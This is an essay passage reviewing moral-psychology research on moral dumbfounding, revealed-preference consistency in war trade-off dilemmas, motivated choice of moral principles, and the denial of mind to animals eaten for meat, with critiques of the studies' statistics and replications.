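People may also be unable to defend a verdict on a single case. Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues called this moral dumbfounding and defined it as "the stubborn and puzzled maintenance of a moral judgment without supporting reasons". In their best-known story, a brother and sister, Mark and Julie, have sex once while on holiday. Julie is on the pill and Mark uses a condom. They enjoy it, decide not to do it again, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards.

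In an unpublished study from 2000, Haidt and his colleagues interviewed 31 students at the University of Virginia about stories of this kind. Only 20 per cent initially said that what Julie and Mark did was OK. An interviewer then challenged the others' reasons, for example by pointing out that the couple had used contraception and that nobody was hurt. By the end 32 per cent said it was OK, and many of the rest said something like "I just know it's wrong". Haidt took this as evidence that the verdict comes from immediate revulsion and that people look for reasons afterwards.

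As Cushman and colleagues note, the rule "it is wrong for a brother and sister to have sex" is enough to account for the verdict in the interviews, and anyone can state it. The interviews therefore don't quite show that people were following a rule they could not state. Haidt's participants could not justify their rule, but most people who can state the action principle would probably also struggle to explain why acting is worse than failing to act.

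Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) argue in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* that people did have reasons, because they didn't believe the story. In their first study, 24 students rated how believable the story's claims were from 0 to 100. The claim that the couple would keep the secret averaged 83, but the claim that their relationship would not suffer averaged only 25, and the claim that there would be no bad consequences for them or those close to them averaged 20.

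In the second study, 28 students went through a copy of Haidt's interview, and 21 condemned the act. The interviewer told 19 of these that "it's a given that no harm has occurred or will occur", and none of them changed their verdict. The 21 gave an average of two reasons each at the start, but fewer than one in three gave any by the end, assuming those who did gave one each. Fifteen of them chose the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. By Haidt's criteria they were dumbfounded, yet all 21 still expected bad consequences for Julie, Mark or those close to them.

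Some people withdrew reasons that the interviewer had not answered. Seventeen had said the act could have caused harm or that it broke a moral rule. The couple's good luck doesn't refute either reason, just as getting home safely doesn't excuse drunk driving. Yet 15 of the 17 dropped at least one such reason. When the interviewer pointed out that they had disavowed harms they still believed in, most said they had felt pressured or had thought they were supposed to assume no harm.

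In the third study, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who had no reasons for their verdict. Of 53 students, 14 believed the act was harmless and thought that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of these 14 had still said the act was not OK. In interviews, one withdrew that verdict, one gave up the principle about harm, and one explained that he had only been reporting what society thinks. The fourth kept both the verdict and the principle and could not reconcile them. Royzman and colleagues count him as the only dumbfounded person in the sample, or about 2 per cent.

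That figure is a fair estimate of how many people the story leaves dumbfounded, but it is weaker evidence of how people behave when they have no reasons, because only three participants sincerely condemned the act without having a reason. One of the three was dumbfounded. The samples were also small, and all the participants were students.

Perhaps people expected harm because they already thought the act was wrong. Royzman and colleagues accept this possibility but reply that a belief about harm is still a reason, wherever it came from. The lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding* cite some evidence for Haidt's side from Haidt and Fredrik Björklund, who reported that an extra mental task made people more dumbfounded without changing their verdicts or making them easier to persuade. If people had to find reasons before reaching a verdict, the task should presumably have affected their verdicts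 too. But the result also fits Royzman's account, because distracted people may struggle to state reasons they do have.

Someone who condemns Julie and Mark but excuses other unusual behaviour between consenting adults may not see the two cases as alike. She may not have accepted the experimenter's statement that nobody was harmed.

### How many civilians for how many soldiers

If people withdraw reasons they still hold, their explanations are a poor guide to their principles. An alternative is to ignore the explanations and test whether their choices are consistent with each other.

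Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, did this with a dilemma about war. Country B's rulers started a war that its civilians opposed, and country A is now certain to win. If A fights only with conventional weapons, 6 million conscripted soldiers from the two sides will die and almost no civilians. If A bombs B's cities and kills 4 million civilians, B will surrender immediately and almost no soldiers will die. A can also choose something in between, and every four civilian deaths will save about six soldiers. Writing *c* for the civilians spared and *s* for the soldiers saved, both in millions, the available outcomes lie on the line

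*s* = 6 − 1.5*c*, with *c* between 0 and 4.

Trolley problems force people to choose between two extremes, but here they can compromise, for example by sparing 2 million civilians and saving 3 million soldiers.

In the experiment's 21 scenarios, between 2 and 7 million soldiers and between 1 and 6 million civilians were at risk, and each civilian death saved between 1.17 and 7 soldiers. Each scenario offered two to seven options, rounded to whole millions, and six scenarios offered only the extremes. The 1,745 participants, all adults in the United States, answered every scenario in each of two rounds. One round used the story above, and in the other, either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered.

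Guzmán and colleagues propose that the mind builds what they call a rightness function. It gives every conceivable outcome a score, and the available outcome with the highest score feels most right. They think that people do this without being aware of it, and that the function lasts only as long as the dilemma does. To describe the average answers, they fitted the function

*v*(*c*, *s*) = α^(1/σ) *c*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) *s*^((σ−1)/σ).

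Here α is the weight on civilians, 1 − α is the weight on soldiers, and σ measures how strongly choices respond to the number of soldiers that each civilian death saves. The estimates of σ were all close to 2, which reduces the function to roughly

*v*(*c*, *s*) = √(α*c*) + √((1−α)*s*).

The weight on civilians was 0.61 in the original story, 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered and 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war. In the scenario with 4 million civilians and 6 million soldiers, the highest-scoring outcome under the original weights spares about 2 million civilians and saves about 2.9 million soldiers. The highest-scoring outcome spares about 2.9 million civilians and saves 1.6 million soldiers if the soldiers volunteered, and spares about 1.6 million civilians and saves 3.7 million soldiers if the civilians supported the war.

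These are averages, and a group's average can be smooth even if its members choose haphazardly. To test individuals, Guzmán and colleagues used the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP), which economists use to check whether a shopper's purchases could all come from one stable set of preferences. Each choice implies that the person considers the chosen option at least as good as every other option available. A person violates GARP if her choices imply, directly or through a chain of comparisons, that one option is at least as good as another and that the other is strictly better. The test assumes that saving more people in one group is better if no fewer are saved in the other.

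An invented example with fractions of a million shows how this works. Write each outcome as (civilians spared, soldiers saved).

1. With 4 million civilians and 6 million soldiers at stake, the available outcomes satisfy *s* = 6 − 1.5*c*. Someone picks (0.4, 5.4). She could have had (1.6, 3.6), so she treats her choice as at least as right as that. And (1.6, 3.6) is better than (1.6, 1.6), because it saves 2 million more soldiers and spares just as many civilians. So (0.4, 5.4) must be more right than (1.6, 1.6).
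2. With 2 million civilians and 8 million soldiers at stake, the available outcomes satisfy *s* = 8 − 4*c*. The same person picks (1.6, 1.6). She could have had (0.4, 6.4), which is better than (0.4, 5.4). So (1.6, 1.6) must be more right than (0.4, 5.4).

No single ranking can contain both conclusions. The choices also look odd, because she was willing to sacrifice 3.6 million civilians when each death saved only 1.5 soldiers, but only 0.4 million when each death saved four.

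The 21 scenarios allow up to 152 violations. Simulated people who chose at random committed a median of 61. In a tougher comparison, simulated people who matched the participants' average response to the numbers, but whose answers came from different participants, committed a median of 45. In the original story, 71 per cent of the real participants committed none.

That figure slightly overstates people's consistency, because anyone who picks the same extreme every time satisfies GARP automatically. The 71 per cent of participants who compromised at least once provide a better test. In the original story, 59 per cent of those who compromised committed no violations, and 92 per cent committed seven or fewer.

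Someone whose answers contain no violations may still have made a mistake. When Guzmán and colleagues took consistent sets of answers and changed one answer at random, 39 per cent of the sets still had no violations. The participants also answered everything in one session of about 15 minutes, so these results are compatible with the week-to-week reversals that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found. A person may apply one set of weights throughout a session and a different set the following week.

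Participants also changed their answers in a sensible direction when the story changed. It seems reasonable to save no more soldiers when they volunteered than when they were conscripted, and to spare no more civilians when they supported the war than when they opposed it. Sixty-nine per cent of participants followed this pattern in all 21 scenarios, compared with under 1 per cent of the simulated people.

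### Could people be doing this consciously?

Guzmán and colleagues argue that deliberate reasoning cannot explain compromises that satisfy GARP, because to avoid violations by reasoning, a person would have to remember up to 435 comparisons between outcomes and check each new choice against them.

This seems too strong, because some very simple rules satisfy GARP without any checking. Someone who always spares half the civilians and saves half the soldiers is, apart from rounding, maximising *c* × *s*, so her choices can never violate GARP. She could follow this rule consciously and state it easily. The rule can't explain the average results, because participants saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them. But it may explain some of the participants who never violated GARP, and it shows that a person can pass the test without weighing anything very carefully.

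The psychologist Joshua Greene had a different complaint. In his dual-process theory, an emotional reaction makes people unwilling to push the man off the footbridge, while slower reasoning about good and bad consequences favours pushing him. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critique of the theory, describes these as independent processes that may compete. Greene had earlier suggested that the emotional reaction works like an alarm, which people cannot weigh against other considerations. Guzmán and colleagues inferred that his theory predicts people will never compromise, and that their results therefore refuted it.

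Greene replied in a letter, *The dual-process theory of moral judgment* (2023), that his theory leaves room for compromises. He pointed to later work in which emotional reactions and assessments of the outcome combine into an overall judgement. His theory also allows people to respond to the number of lives at stake.

In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answer that he missed the main point, which is that the compromises satisfied GARP. Responding to the numbers isn't enough to satisfy it, since simulated people who did so still had a median of 45 violations. Cosmides and colleagues also say the later work tested only how acceptable people found extreme options, and doesn't specify how many civilians should die when the two processes disagree.

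They are right that a theory which doesn't predict particular choices can't explain why the choices fit together. This counts against the current theory, but a more detailed version might do better. If the emotional reaction made each civilian death count for more, and reasoning added up the total, the result could amount to a rightness function. Greene would then have to give up the idea of an alarm that people cannot weigh against anything, which he offered only as speculation.

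### Consistent within a story, but not necessarily between them

GARP checks whether one set of weights fits a person's choices within a single story. It cannot show whether she has the right weights, or whether she would use the same ones for somebody else. In the war dilemma, country A always bombs country B, and participants read in the instructions that they are citizens of neither.

Suppose the countries had names, and a participant gave enemy civilians a weight of 0.5 and allied civilians 0.8. She could answer all 21 scenarios about each country without a violation. Of the real participants, 78 per cent gave different answers in their two rounds, and about half of these had no violations in either. Their different answers had a plausible justification, because consenting to a war may well affect what a person can complain of. But the arithmetic would look the same if only the civilians'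 nationality had changed.

To look for a double standard with this method, an experimenter would have to swap the countries, keep everything else the same and compare each person's weights.

### Bad acts and bad people

Uhlmann, Pizarro and Diermeier (2015) argue in *A Person-Centered Approach to Moral Judgment* that people who judge a wrong are often asking whether the person who did it is good or bad, and treat the act as evidence. On this view, a minor wrong can deserve a stronger reaction than a serious one if it reveals more about the person.

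In one experiment, participants read about a man who beat up either his girlfriend or her cat. They judged beating the girlfriend to be more immoral, but considered the man who beat the cat more cold-hearted and sadistic. Their greater anger at him therefore doesn't show that they cared more about cats than women.

The same split appeared for racism. Participants thought assaulting a black colleague was worse than muttering a racial slur that nobody heard, but they saw the slur as the stronger sign of bad character and were less willing to be friends with the man who muttered it. Evidence that a killer enjoyed the killing likewise lowered people's opinion of him without making the act seem more wrong.

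Uhlmann and colleagues say that an act reveals more about character when it is rare or extreme, when it has few possible motives, and when the person does it quickly or makes a sacrifice to do it. By this standard, asking for an expensive perk can look worse than asking for a much higher salary. In a hypothetical hiring decision, participants would rather pay another candidate an extra $1 million in salary than hire an executive who had asked for a $40,000 marble table. They took the request as a sign that he would put his own interests before the company's.

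This may also account for some dumbfounding. Haidt's other stories included a family that eats its dog after a car kills it, and a man who has sex with a chicken carcass. Participants rated such acts as less immoral than harmful ones like stealing the carcass, but as more revealing of the person's character. Uhlmann and Zhu found that people had more trouble justifying their judgements of the offensive but harmless acts than of the harmful ones. The result reversed when they had to justify their judgements of the people who committed the acts. So a person who says "I can't explain it, it's just wrong" may have a good explanation of why she would avoid someone who did it.

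The pork-eater from earlier could use a similar defence. In a country where almost nobody eats dogs, someone who eats one has ignored a strong local taboo, and she may infer that he is callous. Eating pork there reveals almost nothing about a person's character. She could consistently think worse of the dog-eater while accepting that the two killings are equally wrong, but this defence doesn't work if she also says that killing the dog was worse.

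These inferences about character can be mistaken. Uhlmann and colleagues cite evidence that cruelty to animals predicts a lack of empathy and later antisocial behaviour, so participants may have been right about the man who beat the cat. No comparable evidence supports their suspicion of the executive, and a liking for marble could explain his choice. Survey questions such as "Was it OK?" or "How bad was this?" leave it unclear whether people are judging the act or the person, so researchers comparing verdicts have to ask about each separately.

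## Choosing a moral principle to fit the wanted verdict

People can also state a principle clearly and sincerely believe in it, but have picked it because it supports a verdict they already wanted. *The motivated use of moral principles* (Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues, 2009) gives examples from American politics. Many conservatives opposed research on embryonic stem cells, arguing that saving lives could not justify sacrificing an innocent embryo. Yet conservatives tended to describe civilian deaths in the invasion of Iraq as necessary for a greater good. Many liberals opposed that invasion on the principle that the United States should stay out of other countries' affairs, though they had supported its intervention in Bosnia.

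These examples prove very little, since an embryo differs from an adult civilian and Bosnia differed from Iraq. They do illustrate the suspected process, which has four steps:

1. A person wants to reach a particular verdict.
2. She looks for a general principle that supports it and finds one she respects.
3. She sincerely takes that principle to be general, and believes that it led her to the verdict.
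4. When she wants a different verdict in another case, she picks a different principle.

Revising a principle to fit a verdict isn't a fault in itself. Someone seeking reflective equilibrium does this too, but she then has to apply the revised principle to the next case, even if she dislikes the result. A motivated reasoner drops the principle when it gives a result he dislikes.

### The need for a presentable reason

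The psychologist Ziva Kunda gave the standard account of how wishes affect reasoning in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), which distinguishes accuracy goals from directional goals. A person with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it is, while a person with a directional goal wants a particular answer. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) point out in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* that someone can have both goals at once. However, psychologists usually speak of motivated reasoning only when the directional goal dominates.

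Kunda argues that people try to justify the conclusion they want in a way that would persuade a neutral observer, and draw it only if they succeed. Their reasoning is biased because, when they search their memory for facts and rules, they mostly retrieve those that support that conclusion. They still feel objective, since they don't realise that wanting a different conclusion would have led them to different facts and rules, and perhaps to the opposite verdict.

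Kunda and two colleagues tested this by persuading some people that introversion was desirable and others that extraversion was. The first group recalled more times when they had behaved like introverts, and in another experiment people persuaded the same way recalled such memories faster. There was a limit to how far people could revise their view of themselves. Extraverts who believed introversion was beneficial rated themselves as less extraverted, but still much more extraverted than introverts rated themselves.

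Moral principles probably leave people more room to reach the conclusion they want than memories do. A woman who goes to a party every weekend will struggle to convince herself that she is a recluse. But "the greater good sometimes requires a sacrifice" and "never kill an innocent person" both have respectable defenders, and most people feel some attraction to each, so she can defend either verdict on a trolley case without embarrassment. She will find it much harder to defend different verdicts on two cases that differ only in a way nobody would accept as a reason.

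People have less room to choose a convenient principle if they have already committed to one. In Uhlmann and Cohen's *Constructed Criteria* (2005), participants assessed male and female applicants for jobs that people associate with one sex. They decided that the job required whichever qualifications the applicant of the preferred sex happened to have, rather than rating the men and women as having different strengths. This discrimination disappeared when participants had to commit to their criteria before learning the applicant's sex. That is good evidence that the choice of criteria produced the bias, although participants were judging merit rather than right and wrong.

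### Which facts about a victim should matter?

Uhlmann and colleagues first needed to know which reasons people would be willing to give. They asked 238 students at the University of California, Irvine, which facts about a victim should influence a decision to harm someone for the greater good. Eighty-seven per cent said that race should not, and the same percentage ruled out nationality. Slightly more ruled out the victim's birthday (92 per cent) and weight (90 per cent). Just over half ruled out health, and only 38 per cent ruled out age. Liberals and conservatives gave similar answers.

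Most of these students would therefore be morally inconsistent if the victim's race changed their verdict. Thirteen per cent accepted race as relevant, and others may have thought so without wanting to admit it.

### Chip and Tyrone

In the first experiment, 88 students read about someone who throws a large man in front of a trolley to save 100 people trapped in a bus. In one version, the man is Tyrone Payton and the 100 people are members of the New York Philharmonic. In the other, he is Chip Ellsworth III and they belong to the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. Uhlmann and colleagues chose these names to suggest the characters' race without stating it.

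The students rated how justified and how moral the act was. They then rated general statements, for example that an innocent death is sometimes necessary to save more people, or that nobody should ever violate the principle against killing innocents. Uhlmann and colleagues combined all the ratings into one score for consequentialism.

Liberals gave more consequentialist answers when the victim was Chip than when he was Tyrone. For participants one standard deviation to the left of the sample's political average, the gap between the two versions was roughly one standard deviation of the scores, judging by the reported margins of error. Participants equally far to the right showed almost no gap, though they may have been moderates, because the sample as a whole leaned left. The experiment did not find that conservatives were more likely to sacrifice Tyrone, although Discover's *Given the choice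 liberals would rather kill whitey* reported that they were.

Liberals might have been thinking about the orchestras and not about the man, so the second experiment varied only the name of the man in its scenario. Its 176 participants, Cornell students and adults in Southern California, read about a man so badly injured that he could not survive. Someone had to decide whether to throw him off an overcrowded lifeboat to stop it sinking. Liberals again gave more consequentialist answers about Chip, but the gap was only about half a standard deviation.

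In the Californian group, 79 per cent of those who read about Chip guessed he was White, and 64 per cent of those who read about Tyrone guessed he was Black. Ninety-two per cent said they would have given the same answers if the man's race had been different. Liberals were no better than conservatives at guessing the intended race, so they probably hadn't just noticed the man's race more often. Uhlmann and colleagues think liberals reacted against sacrificing a Black man because they care more about racial inequality.

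The names suggest class as well as race. "Chip Ellsworth III" sounds rich, and some liberals may have had less sympathy for him for that reason. The pattern held among participants who guessed the man's race as intended, but this doesn't separate the effect of race from that of class. The survey also had no question about whether a victim's wealth should matter.

The combined score is a more serious problem. To show that people choose principles to fit their verdicts, an experiment has to show that their agreement with the general statements changed. Uhlmann and colleagues combined those ratings with ratings of the particular act and don't report them separately. The ratings correlated with each other, so agreement with the general statements probably changed to some extent. But participants always rated the statements after rating the act, and they may simply have wanted their answers to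 be consistent.

### Why people gave both men the same answer

Perhaps the liberals saw nothing wrong with treating the two men differently. They might have believed, for instance, that past injustice gives a Black man's life a stronger claim to protection. Uhlmann and colleagues call this position naive particularism, after Dancy's view, and a liberal who held it would not be inconsistent.

To test this, the researchers gave both trolley stories to the same 38 students, on separate pages, and varied which came first. A student should give the same answer to both stories unless she regards race as a reason to answer differently. The table shows the average scores, where 0 is the average for the whole sample and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

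| Participants | First story | Second story |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals who read about Tyrone first | −0.45 | −0.51 |
| Liberals who read about Chip first | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Conservatives who read about Tyrone first | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Conservatives who read about Chip first | −0.18 | −0.10 |

The students carried their first answer over to the second story. Their two scores correlated at .98, and 24 of the 38 gave the same score twice. When Uhlmann and colleagues asked directly whether race should affect such decisions, all 38 said no. So the liberals who were harsher about sacrificing Tyrone would not defend a principle that protected him more than Chip. They apparently thought they were applying a general rule against killing innocents, and then applied it to Chip too.

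Kunda's account would predict this. Once a student has rejected the sacrifice of Tyrone on principle, she has to find a difference between the two men before she can approve of sacrificing Chip. The obvious difference is race, which she cannot give as a reason, even to herself. In the political examples, the cases differ in so many ways that people easily find a reason they can give for switching principles.

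The result has limits, though. A correlation of .98 is too high for two fresh judgements. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found a correlation of .66 when people rated the same dilemmas a week apart. The students must have been repeating their answers, and someone who privately thought that race mattered might have done the same to avoid looking prejudiced. The study also doesn't show anyone taking the fourth step, because no liberal used one principle for Tyrone and then a different one for Chip. The evidence that they would have done so comes from comparing liberals who saw Tyrone first with others who saw Chip first.

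That comparison is statistically weak. Uhlmann and colleagues report that the order of the stories affected liberals and conservatives differently, with *p* = .03. If there were no such difference, chance would produce a result at least this strong about 3 times in 100. But their test has 68 error degrees of freedom, which is roughly the number of independent observations minus the number of quantities the model estimates. With 38 people, a comparison between people should have at most 38 independent observations. Counting each person's two answers separately (76) and subtracting the model's eight terms gives 68.

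Two answers that correlate at .98 contain hardly more information than one. If the analysis counts each person once, 34 degrees of freedom remain, the test statistic falls from 4.82 to about 2.4, and *p* rises to about .13. The effect of politics on the first answer is then not significant at the usual .05 level. The second answers still matched the first, so the evidence about how students regarded race is less affected. Counting each person more than once also made the test for a difference between Chip and Tyrone too insensitive, but a similar correction still shows no clear difference.

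### Civilians in Iraq

The effect in the first three experiments came from liberals, perhaps because they cared more about the outcome of the case. Hutmacher and colleagues suggest that people are more prone to motivated reasoning when a question bears on their identity. If so, conservatives should show more of the effect on a subject that bears more on theirs.

Early in the Iraq War, Uhlmann and colleagues asked 144 students in California about an attack that kills innocent civilians. In one version, American forces attack Iraqi insurgents and Iraqi civilians die. In the other, the insurgents attack American forces and American civilians die. In both versions, the attackers' leaders foresee the deaths but don't intend them, and accept them for the sake of a greater good.

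Conservatives were more accepting of the attack that killed Iraqis, by roughly 0.6 standard deviations. Liberals leaned slightly the other way, but that difference could easily be due to chance. This was statistically the strongest result of the five experiments (*p* < .01), and it makes selective principles hard to treat as peculiar to the left.

The two versions are less well matched than the lifeboat pair, however, because they change the attackers and their cause as well as the victims. A conservative who thought that the Americans were fighting a just war and the insurgents were not had a reason to judge the attacks differently. Different prior beliefs about the facts could also give someone a reason to do so. The students who called nationality irrelevant had answered a question only about the victim. Also, approving of either attack doesn't make someone a consequentialist, since a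 deontologist who accepts the doctrine of double effect may approve of it because the leaders did not intend the deaths.

### Priming people with patriotism

Participants in these experiments already had their political views. To show that wanting a verdict causes people to choose a particular principle, an experimenter would have to change what they want. Uhlmann and colleagues tried to do this with priming, in which exposure to certain words is supposed to influence a later judgement without the person noticing. They had 92 students unscramble 11 sentences. For half of the students, five of the sentences contained words such as "flag" and "loyal". For the other half, five contained words such as "diversity" and "equal". Each student then judged one of the two military attacks.

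When the victims were Iraqi, students who had seen the patriotic words scored 4.17 on a seven-point scale of consequentialism, compared with 3.59 for those who had seen the multicultural words. When the victims were American, the scores were 3.60 and 3.93, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The priming therefore seemed to affect the two versions differently, but the evidence was borderline (*p* = .05). The paper also gives the two groups' average political orientations as 4.30 and 4.71 and the overall average as 3.43, which cannot all be right.

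In 2009, Uhlmann and colleagues described this kind of priming as extensively validated and cited two studies for the method, both of which have since come into doubt. The first was a 1979 experiment by Thomas Srull and Robert Wyer, in which unscrambling hostile sentences made people see a stranger as more hostile. *Registered Replication Report on Srull and Wyer (1979)* (Isoni, 2018) reports the combined result of a later attempt by several laboratories to replicate it. The priming raised ratings of the stranger's hostility by only 0.08 scale points, and it lowered ratings of how hostile his behaviour was by the same amount.

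The second study, by John Bargh and colleagues in 1996, reported that words about old age made people walk more slowly. According to Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026), a later team with a larger sample and objective measurement could not reproduce the effect. Bargh replied that their procedure differed from his, but Replication Index doubts that at least one of the alleged differences existed. If hostile sentences barely change how hostile a stranger seems, it is hard to believe that five sentences about flags and loyalty changed people's views on killing civilians, so that priming experiment adds very little to the case.

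### How far to trust the results

Most of the participants were students at three American universities, and the samples ranged from 38 to 176 people. The *p*-values are another reason for caution, because in four of the five experiments the main result had a *p*-value between .03 and .05. If each experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, only about a quarter of the significant results should have a *p*-value between .01 and .05. The chance that at least four out of five would is about 2 per cent.

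If each experiment had only a 50 per cent chance of detecting the effect, *p*-values near .05 would be common, but all five experiments would succeed only about 3 per cent of the time (0.5 to the fifth power). Uhlmann and colleagues may have been lucky. They may also have run unsuccessful experiments that they did not publish, or analysed the data in other ways that gave weaker results. Leaving out such results was common in psychology at the time, and nothing shows that these researchers were worse than others.

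Repeating the five experiments with a few thousand people would settle much of this, but searches found no direct replication of any of them. FORRT's *Moral Hypocrisy*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a failed preregistered attempt in 2024 to replicate a related study of how group membership affects moral flexibility.

Some later research supports parts of the account. Across three studies, *A Tale of Two Tweets* found that liberals wanted harsher consequences for a public figure who had posted anti-Black tweets than for one who had posted anti-White tweets. This fits the reactions to Chip and Tyrone, but it is evidence about people's verdicts, not their principles. A liberal could also openly defend the difference by arguing that anti-Black tweets do more harm.

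*Freedom of Racist Speech*, by White and Crandall, reports a closer test in eight studies with 1,624 participants. Participants judged whether free speech protected people who had sung racist songs or posted racist comments. Those with more racial prejudice were more likely to say that it did, with an average correlation of .43. Prejudice did not predict support for free speech when the same words attacked coworkers instead. In one story, described by White, Crandall and Davis (2022), a university expels fraternity members for an anti-Black chant. More prejudiced participants were more likely to think the expulsion violated free speech, but prejudice did not predict judgements of the control stories.

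These studies measured support for a principle directly, which the combined scores for Chip and Tyrone did not, and their sample was much larger. But researchers can't randomly assign people to be prejudiced, so something else associated with prejudice may explain the correlation.

It also matters whether people think their principle applies to all cases. Eftedal (2021) raises this problem with earlier research on free speech. In one of those studies, from 2014, conservatives were readier to ban abortion activists from handing out leaflets on a campus if the activists were pro-choice, and liberals were readier to ban them if they were pro-life. Some of these people may have openly believed that certain opinions deserve less protection. Others may have believed that the same rule should cover all opinions, but adjusted it for the ones they disliked. Both groups would give the same verdicts,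 but only the second would be choosing a principle to fit the verdict.

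## Excusing practices one takes part in

Someone who takes part in a questionable practice can excuse it by changing her view of the facts rather than her principles. For example, she may still believe that it is wrong to make animals suffer for trivial reasons, but decide that the animals feel very little, avoid finding out how much they feel, tell herself that the practice is normal or necessary, or hold somebody else responsible for it.

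The psychologist Albert Bandura grouped such moves under the term moral disengagement. In his account, people usually keep to their moral standards because they expect to feel guilty if they don't, and disengagement lets them do harm without the guilt. He listed eight forms. Three make the act look better (citing a worthy purpose, using mild words, comparing it with something worse). Two shift responsibility, either to an authority or across a group. The other three are playing down the harm, denying the victim's human qualities and blaming the victim.

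Eating meat is a convenient case to study because most people do it and most also dislike harming animals. Psychologists call this combination the meat paradox.

### Lowering one's opinion of a cow

In *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status*, Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian (2010) gave people either dried beef or dried nuts to eat and then asked them about animals. Those who ate beef felt less obliged to show moral concern for animals in general and gave a cow a lower moral status. Eating beef also lowered their estimate of the cow's capacity to suffer, but only indirectly, through its statistical link with another rating, which is weaker evidence than a direct difference between the groups.

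In the first study in *Don't Mind Meat?* (Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues, 2012), 63 meat-eating students in Australia rated 32 animals on ten mental capacities, such as pain, fear, memory and planning. The students gave lower ratings to animals they were more willing to eat, with a correlation of −.42. (The paper gives *p* < .001, but a correlation of that size across 32 animals gives about .02.) People may avoid eating animals they already think have minds, and a prawn presumably does have less of a mind than a gorilla, so the correlation doesn't show that appetite affects belief.

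In the second study, 66 meat-eaters rated the capacities of a cow and a sheep on a scale from 1 (definitely does not possess the capacity) to 7 (definitely does). The first animal was going to another paddock to eat grass, and the second was going to an abattoir to be killed and butchered for supermarkets. The average rating fell from 4.30 for the grazing animal to 4.08 for the one going to the abattoir. The abattoir always came second, so people might just have given lower ratings the second time.

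The third study is the most informative because it randomly assigned some people a stake. Its 120 participants first rated a cow or a sheep. Later they agreed to taste whatever food the experimenters gave them, and wrote an essay about how meat gets from the farm to the shop. Half expected to taste roast beef or lamb afterwards, and half expected apples. All could see both foods while they wrote. They then rated the other animal, which was the one that those expecting meat were about to eat. Ratings fell from 4.31 to 4.03 among people expecting meat, and barely moved, from 4.40 to 4.38, among people expecting apples.

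The apple group's steady ratings also make it less likely that repetition caused the fall in the second study. But they are hard to reconcile with that study's main result. There, a reminder of slaughter was enough to lower the ratings, while here people wrote a whole essay on meat production with no effect unless they expected to eat meat. Bastian and colleagues suggest that the essay-writers could avoid graphic words like "butchered", and that the apples gave them a momentary escape. Both explanations are reasonable, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the results.

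### How well the finding has held up

Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, repeated the first two studies with 959 American meat-eaters. The correlation between mind and edibility was −.45. Ratings fell by 0.30 standard deviations after the abattoir description, compared with 0.40 in the original. The abattoir description again came second, so this result has the same weakness as the original. They did not repeat the roast beef study. FORRT's database entry on the original paper, *Don't Mind Meat?*, lists no other attempt to replicate it.

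In *Meating of the Minds*, Tan, Bastian and Smillie (2024) asked people to rate the mind of a cow or a pig twice, once with a picture of it in a field and once with a picture of its slaughter, and varied the order of the pictures. In the first study, 311 American omnivores chose a meat dish to cook that week and rated the animal's mind 0.15 standard deviations lower when shown its slaughter. In a second study of 232 people, the difference was 0.11 standard deviations.

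The original effect size of 0.40 isn't comparable with Tan and colleagues' figures, which are about a third as large. The original figure is the average drop divided by how much the drop varied between people. Tan and colleagues divided the average drop by how much the ratings themselves varied, which is a larger number. Calculated the original way, their results are about 0.18 and 0.15. On the seven-point scale, the original drop was 0.22 points and theirs were 0.20 and 0.12, so their first study matched the original fairly well. The second is less encouraging, because people who only read that the animal was about to be slaughtered, which is closest to the original procedure, lowered their ratings by just 0.04 points, which was not significant.

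A fifth of a point is also a small change, and nobody seems to have concluded that cows are mindless. Even the people about to eat beef or lamb gave an average rating just above the middle of the scale. That average combines capacities as different as pain and planning, and doubting that cows can plan doesn't make hurting them more excusable. The psychologists suggest that small adjustments may build up over a lifetime of meals, which is possible, but hour-long experiments can't show it.

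### Is guilt the cause?

Bastian and colleagues attribute their results to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs and conduct conflict. They prefer this to Bandura's account because he focused mostly on how people justify acts that society condemns, and society doesn't condemn eating meat. In the roast-beef study, people who lowered their ratings more reported fewer unpleasant feelings, though the correlation was only −.19. Tan and colleagues found no significant link between denial and feeling better in their first study and a modest one in their second.

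The dissonance account also predicts that people who feel close to animals should lower their ratings of animals' minds more when they see the slaughter, because people who care nothing for animals have no conflict to relieve. Tan and colleagues' first study did not find this. People who scored lower on a personality trait called intellect (roughly, engagement with abstract ideas) and people with more volatile emotions did lower their ratings more, but neither result replicated in the second study.

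*The 'me' in meat* tests more directly whether people excuse eating meat to protect their self-image. If they do, boosting their self-image should make the excuses less necessary. In two experiments with about 245 people each, participants judged eating animals more wrong after such a boost. A preregistered experiment with 719 people failed to replicate this, and the boost had no detectable effect on beliefs about animal minds in any of the three experiments. Having a stake in a practice does seem to shift people's beliefs slightly, but the evidence that guilt causes this is weak.

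### Knowing that pigs are clever

People can also accept an inconvenient fact but give it no weight. In *When meat gets personal, animals' minds matter less*, Piazza and Loughnan (2016) had 59 Americans read about trablans, fictional animals that scientists discover on another planet and consider hunting for food. Among those told that trablans were intelligent, 93.5 per cent voted against hunting them, compared with 60.7 per cent of those told that they were not. So people evidently think that intelligence matters.

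The next experiment compared pigs with trablans and tapirs, which people eat in parts of Asia and South America. The 143 British participants all ate pork. Each read that one of the animals was either cleverer or less clever than a dog, and that people farm it for meat in cruel conditions. They then rated how wrong it was to eat the animal, and how bad and guilty they felt about eating it and about its treatment. In a third experiment, 117 people read about clever or unintelligent pigs. Some gave their own reactions, and others predicted those of John, a dog owner whose favourite food is bacon. The table shows the average scores for moral standing, on a scale from 0 to 100.

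| Judgement | Unintelligent | Intelligent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 43.7 | 52.7 | 9.0 |
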